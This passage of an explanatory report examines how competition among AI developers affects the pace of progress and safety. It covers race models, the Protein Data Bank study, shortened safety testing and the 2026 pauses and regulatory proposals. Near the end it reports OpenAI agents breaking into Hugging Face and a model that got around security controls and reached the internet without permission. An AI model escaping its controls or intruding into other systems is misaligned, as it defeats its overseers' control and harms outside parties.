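Several developers spend money on finding the same methods and training similar models. Suppose three firms each have a third of the computing that one firm would have had. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the single firm could train a model of a given size

ln 3 / ln 4.1 = 0.78

years sooner, or about nine months. The three firms would lag by nine months for good, unless rivalry also made them spend more. If it raised the growth of compute to 5-fold a year, they would catch up with the single firm after about five and a half years and then pull ahead. If it tripled total spending at once, there would be no delay at all.

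Competition also gives developers a reason to keep their discoveries secret. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But when OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. When METR wrote a report on Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

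McCandlish also had a safety reason for the redactions, since faster rivals would increase the risks METR worries about. If the redactions worked as intended, other developers will have to find the hidden methods themselves. Secrecy therefore slows the industry, even though the firm keeping the secret may move faster because it expects to profit for longer.

Launches take staff and chips that could have gone to research. The staff that OpenAI moved to ChatGPT in its "code red" may have improved the product without advancing the frontier. A developer that wins many new customers also needs chips to serve them. It can rent more, but when the whole industry is short of capacity, serving those customers may delay its next training run.

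Imitators take away some of the profit. Epoch's scores show how long open models took to reach the level of earlier closed ones.

| Closed model | Release | First open model to score as high | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |
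| o3 | April 2025 | None by December 2025 | Over 7 months |

Many of the scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact delays are uncertain. Still, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 and much less time to match the first reasoning models. A shorter delay reduces what a developer can earn from a discovery. Todd thinks competition from open models is already fierce enough to keep prices below what AI is worth to customers.

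Cheap open models could slow progress at the frontier if they take revenue that closed developers would have spent on their next large training run. They could also speed it up by forcing those developers to offer something better. Nobody knows how much more closed developers would have spent on research if they had kept that revenue.

### What rivals gain from each other

Nobody can predict exactly how well a large model will turn out. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. When results vary this much, it helps to have several teams trying.

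If the differences were pure luck and followed a log-normal distribution, the best of three attempts would typically be about 3.4 times as efficient as an average one. That would slightly more than make up for each firm having only a third of the computing power.

The real benefit must be smaller. Some of the differences come from errors in the compute estimates, and some models do badly on MMLU-Pro because their developers built them for other work. A single firm could also run three small experiments and then use all its chips on the best one. Separate firms help most when they disagree about what to try, because one firm may fund an idea that another doubts will work.

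People carry ideas between firms. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers for its new laboratory in 2025. California, where many of these firms are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A researcher can't legally take confidential documents to a new job, but will remember which approaches failed. This keeps the new employer from repeating some of the old one's mistakes, though the departure disrupts the researcher's former team.

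Firms can also learn a lot from a product without seeing how its developer made it. Once OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason gave good results, its rivals knew the approach was worth the money and could concentrate on making it work well. DeepSeek then published a detailed description of how it had trained R1, which others could use.

When firms copy a rival's discovery, several teams are soon working to improve it. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro briefly passed OpenAI's best reasoning model seven months after OpenAI released its first ones. But copying depends on someone having already made the discovery, so it can't by itself prove that rivalry speeds up progress at the frontier.

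### How to test the effect

Comparing progress before and after GPT-4 lost its lead can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of reasoning models, larger budgets and AI assistance, which arrived at overlapping times. All the leading firms also competed throughout the period when the index rose quickly, so there is no example of progress without rivals to compare against. Researchers would need cases where rivalry changed and the other causes didn't, or where rivalry changed more for some developers than for others.

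Surprise releases by rivals can help researchers estimate how competition affects research spending. Before DeepSeek released R1, American developers differed in how much they depended on selling the kind of reasoning that R1 offered cheaply. A researcher could compare the more dependent developers with the less dependent ones before and after the release. If the more dependent firms increased their spending on reasoning research by 40% over the next six months and the others by 25%, the 15-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of the surprise, provided that spending would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

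Such a study should measure research budgets, chip orders or changes in what researchers work on, because launch dates can move without any new research. Benchmark scores would be too imprecise. If rivalry made progress 10% faster, it would add about 1.5 points a year to Epoch's index, but the 90% range for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone is nearly 7 points wide. The effect would take more than four years to add up to that much, and many other surprises would have happened by then.

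METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can sometimes get better data. A team with similar access to several developers could read the research plans each wrote before R1 and see which changed afterward. The team would have to choose the release and the comparison in advance, because otherwise it could pick whichever rival's launch happened to precede an increase in spending.

Sudden changes in the supply of computing could help to separate the effect of rivalry on a firm's motives from the effect of having more money. Suppose a fire or a late shipment of chips delays a rival's new data centre by six months. If the leader then puts off a planned research project, it was probably working faster because of the rival. A delay at the leader's own data centre would only show how much its progress depends on chips. The test fails if the leader rents the chips the rival can't use, so the delay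 would have to affect capacity that others couldn't take over. American export controls on chips for China, which began in October 2022, are a larger shock of this kind. But they also gave Chinese developers a reason to find methods that need less computing, and some of those methods later reached American firms.

Another approach is to compare kinds of work where several developers compete for customers with kinds where few do. Coding agents have improved quickly and face intense competition. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI increasingly finds that better models make little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Competition for programmers as customers could explain the contrast, but so could the fact that models are easier to train on work that a computer can check.

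A fairer comparison would use two tasks that are equally easy to check but differ in how many AI developers want the customers. Programming languages might work, because AI developers compete hard for people who write Python, while fewer have reason to care about old languages that only some banks and government offices still use. The comparison would have to account for the smaller amount of training material in the old languages and for skills that carry over between languages. If Python skills carried over completely, models would improve just as quickly in the old languages, and the comparison would show no effect even if competition for Python programmers had driven all the progress.

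## What happens when a developer slows down and its rivals do not

Developers who say that competition sets their pace mean that a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers, investors or influence to a rival that didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic partly tested this in 2026, when each delayed training its strongest models. Economists had already modelled whether firms would slow down, though most studied an extreme case in which firms race towards a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

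### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would hit every firm, whichever one caused it.

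In an economic model where the industry's total resources are fixed, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when more firms compete. All the extra speed comes at the expense of safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms still race. To see why, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm 400. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, the winner can expect

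0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25

If more firms join the race and the risk rises to 25%, the winner's expected payoff is −25. A loser's is −100, because it suffers any catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it itself than have a rival do so.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can make now or later. In the paper's "suicide region", competition makes firms invest as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. Both results hold only if the winner gets a large prize and everyone else gets little, which is not the case in today's AI market.

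Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can slow its rivals by slowing down. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), when one firm credibly commits to safer development, its competitors become more cautious too, which can leave every firm better off.

The same effect appears in Lee and Wilde's patent race, where a firm with a slower rival has less reason to hurry. In the earlier two-firm example, if one firm halved its rate of success, its rival would spend about a quarter less on research. The slower firm's expected profit would still fall from 0.61 to 0.55, while the rival's would rise to 0.80. If the firm cut its rate by only about a seventh, its profit would hardly change. A small slowdown may therefore cost a firm little, but the rival's response makes up for only part of the profit lost in a large one. If the firms share a risk of catastrophe,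 the firm that slows down also gains from making the race safer.

### When two firms launch too early

In the AGI models, firms cannot correct a mistake. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies products that a firm can withdraw if they prove unsafe. Each of two firms can launch immediately or spend a period testing first. A firm whose product proves unsafe pays for some of the harm and leaves the market. If only one firm launches early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival launches.

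Suppose the tests catch every fault. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one. If each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, an untested launch loses 0.1 on average in its first period. The firms would therefore earn the most in total if both waited. The table shows one firm's expected profit over two equally weighted periods when the two products' risks have a correlation of 0.5.

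| Early launcher's later share | Launch, rival waits | Launch, rival launches | Wait, rival waits | Wait, rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 55% | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

When the early launcher keeps 70%, each firm does better by launching early, whether or not its rival does. Both launch early and earn 0.39 each, although they would have earned 0.44 each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 60%, each firm does best by matching its rival, so the fear of missing out can start a race that neither wants. At 55%, both firms wait.

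This kind of race is more likely when the firms' products have similar risks. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects to face a rival later and has more to gain from entering the market first.

Competition can instead delay launches when tests are unreliable and the two products share the same faults. Each firm then prefers to let the other launch first and discover the problems. One or both may wait even when they would earn more in total by launching together.

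The danger of launching too early therefore depends heavily on how many customers the first firm keeps. It probably keeps few on OpenRouter, but a bank that has built its systems around one supplier may be much harder for rivals to win back.

### How knowing a rival's progress adds risk

Leaderboards show developers how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

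"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards the others.

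Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners.

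If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, e. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, just low enough that its rival couldn't win even by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 70%. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks.

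The table gives the overall risk when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The harm from knowing rivals' capabilities depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that even the smallest lead is certain to decide the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes that assumption. If luck also matters, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. Sharing information about capabilities is then often safer than keeping it private. Sharing is still dangerous for teams that learn they are nearly level, as the leading AI developers roughly are,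 though none of their launches has decided the race.

### What rivalry did to protein research

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured the effects of racing among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The study used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates each team's progress and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data.

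They predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a normal distribution, that drop would take an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

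Hill and Stein tested whether promising structures were lower in quality because they were harder to solve. Adjusting for complexity hardly changed the result. They also looked at publicly funded structural genomics teams, which have less reason to race. These teams aim to cover a wide variety of proteins, and only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with over 80% of the rest. The link between promise and low quality was weaker for these teams, as one would expect if racing was part of the cause. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought they faced strong competition reported that they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

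Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of cost estimates.

A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten in these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they got less attention than the winners. People can evidently rush for a prize much smaller than the one in the AGI models.

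The biologists saved time mainly by stopping earlier, which is closer to shortening a model's tests than to finding a better way to train it. The comparison with AI is limited, because a developer can often fix a product after launch, and customers may notice the faults before a rival does.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the process, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation,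 and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period isn't always worse. But these tests mostly find problems that somebody has thought to look for. A week of testing would probably miss a danger like the one that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

In March 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it labelled experimental, but did not publish the model card, which describes the model's safety tests, until about three weeks later.

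OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also account for what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models with dangerous abilities, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

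Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell short. From October 2024 the policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival reached the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would add little to the total risk. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic would no longer stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

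The argument that a second unprotected model adds little risk depends on whether the two models' dangers overlap. Suppose each model alone has a 5% chance of enabling a disaster. If the second would only help the same criminals do the same thing, the total risk stays near 5%. If the risks are independent, the total nearly doubles to 9.75%.

A conditional promise gives rivals some reason to hold back, because the firm making it has said it will match their restraint. But a rival that wants to go faster knows that doing so can release the other firm from its promise. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result requires a commitment that competitors believe, and Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier pledge will have made the next one harder to believe.

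### The pauses of 2026

By August 2026 a public letter was calling for the industry to prepare to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow the most advanced AI if the risks required it. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed almost at once, and Musk also expressed support.

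OpenAI had already paused some training after the July break-in. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped evaluating these models, and that the company says the pause did hurt its competitive position. The Yicai article doesn't quantify the harm or give the length of the pause.

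OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic, Meta, Google and Alibaba had all released new ones in November by the time OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. That launch shows that a firm can pause training and still have a new product to sell.

Anthropic's delay came later, and Amodei said no incident caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and begun to train sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them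 to make up for some of the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic chose a good moment to slow down. It had just released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all launched models in the weeks after the planned start of training, but Anthropic's customers already had a new model. A six-week delay is about as long as the median leader stays on top of Epoch AI's index, so the main harm to Anthropic may come when its next flagship is due.

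The size of that cost depends on whether rivals also wait. The model in the earlier example costs $1 billion to develop and brings in an extra $180 million a month until a rival matches it, so a six-month lead leaves a profit of $80 million. If the developer launches six weeks late and its rival doesn't, the lead shrinks to four and a half months and the profit becomes a loss of $190 million. If both launch six weeks late, the lead is still six months, and each firm earns its money later but loses little of it.

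There is no good measure of customers lost to any of these pauses. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported in September that the companies' pledges had unsettled some start-ups that buy from them, but worried customers may stay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, but a broker recommended the shares and the company joined an MSCI index on the same day, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay.

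### Speed limits and caps

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei sees this as a small first step towards preventing AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

The 14-day wait is a very small step. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, researchers who work at the old speed for 14 days lose about 2.3 days of work at the new speed. UA.News reports that Amodei wants the law to begin with a longer wait of roughly 60 to 90 days for significantly stronger models. On the same assumption, researchers would lose 10 to 15 days per model. The loss grows as AI contributes more to research. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would lose them 45 days.

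Amodei proposed this limit as part of a set of principles for a federal law, because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind everyone. Developers would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government bodies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban a release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do at banks. The law could also restrict the computing power that firms use to improve AI or, as Amodei prefers, forbid them to train and deploy models beyond a given level of ability without suitable safeguards.

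Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a developer would have to show that it could handle the risks there. It would start by showing that people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it. They also want the industry to follow common safety rules, since a careful company would otherwise lose to a reckless one.

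A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A model that gives each correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons hard. For example, if one model splits a passage into 25 tokens and scores 4, an equally good model that splits it into 20 longer tokens scores 5.7. Firms would have to agree on how to calculate it before they could check whether a rival was obeying the limit.

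OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limit and what would happen to a firm that broke it. A developer that expected its rivals to cheat would have the same reason to hurry as before.

### Public safety or a cartel?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees no need to slow down. His company sells the chips that developers use and would get fewer orders if they built fewer new models. Trump has also been sceptical of calls for a slowdown.

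Others suspect the leading developers of protecting themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it was frightening people into accepting rules that would keep competitors out. Critics found new grounds for suspicion in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. One of its main lobbyists then promised revisions to the part about whether federal rules would override state law. Amodei says new rules should apply only to firms at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where that line falls. Small developers and makers of open models therefore can't tell whether the rules would cover them.

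The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation. He thinks regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and many of them distrust the industry. Business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important.

Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, points out that a slowdown would benefit the developers financially. Each generation of models costs far more than the last, and investors could see a clearer path to profit if the firms stopped spending billions on the race. The economic models show the same incentive. In the Toulouse example, both firms earn more when both wait, so two firms that cared only about profit would sign the same agreement as two that cared only about safety. Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point that firms may ask for common regulation because it frees them from the pressure to sacrifice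 safety.

A delay may benefit the public if it makes a dangerous product safer, but when the danger is small, customers only wait longer and perhaps pay more. Knowing that developers are acting in their own interest isn't enough to tell which case applies.

A private agreement to slow down could also be illegal, because competition authorities may treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether developers are allowed to coordinate in this way. A slowdown required by law would avoid this problem and also bind firms that hadn't volunteered.

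If Anthropic extends its delay beyond January, the effect on its business might not appear until the second half of 2027, according to a Yahoo Finance assessment cited by UA.News. Customers would then be comparing its models with whatever OpenAI and Google had trained in the meantime.
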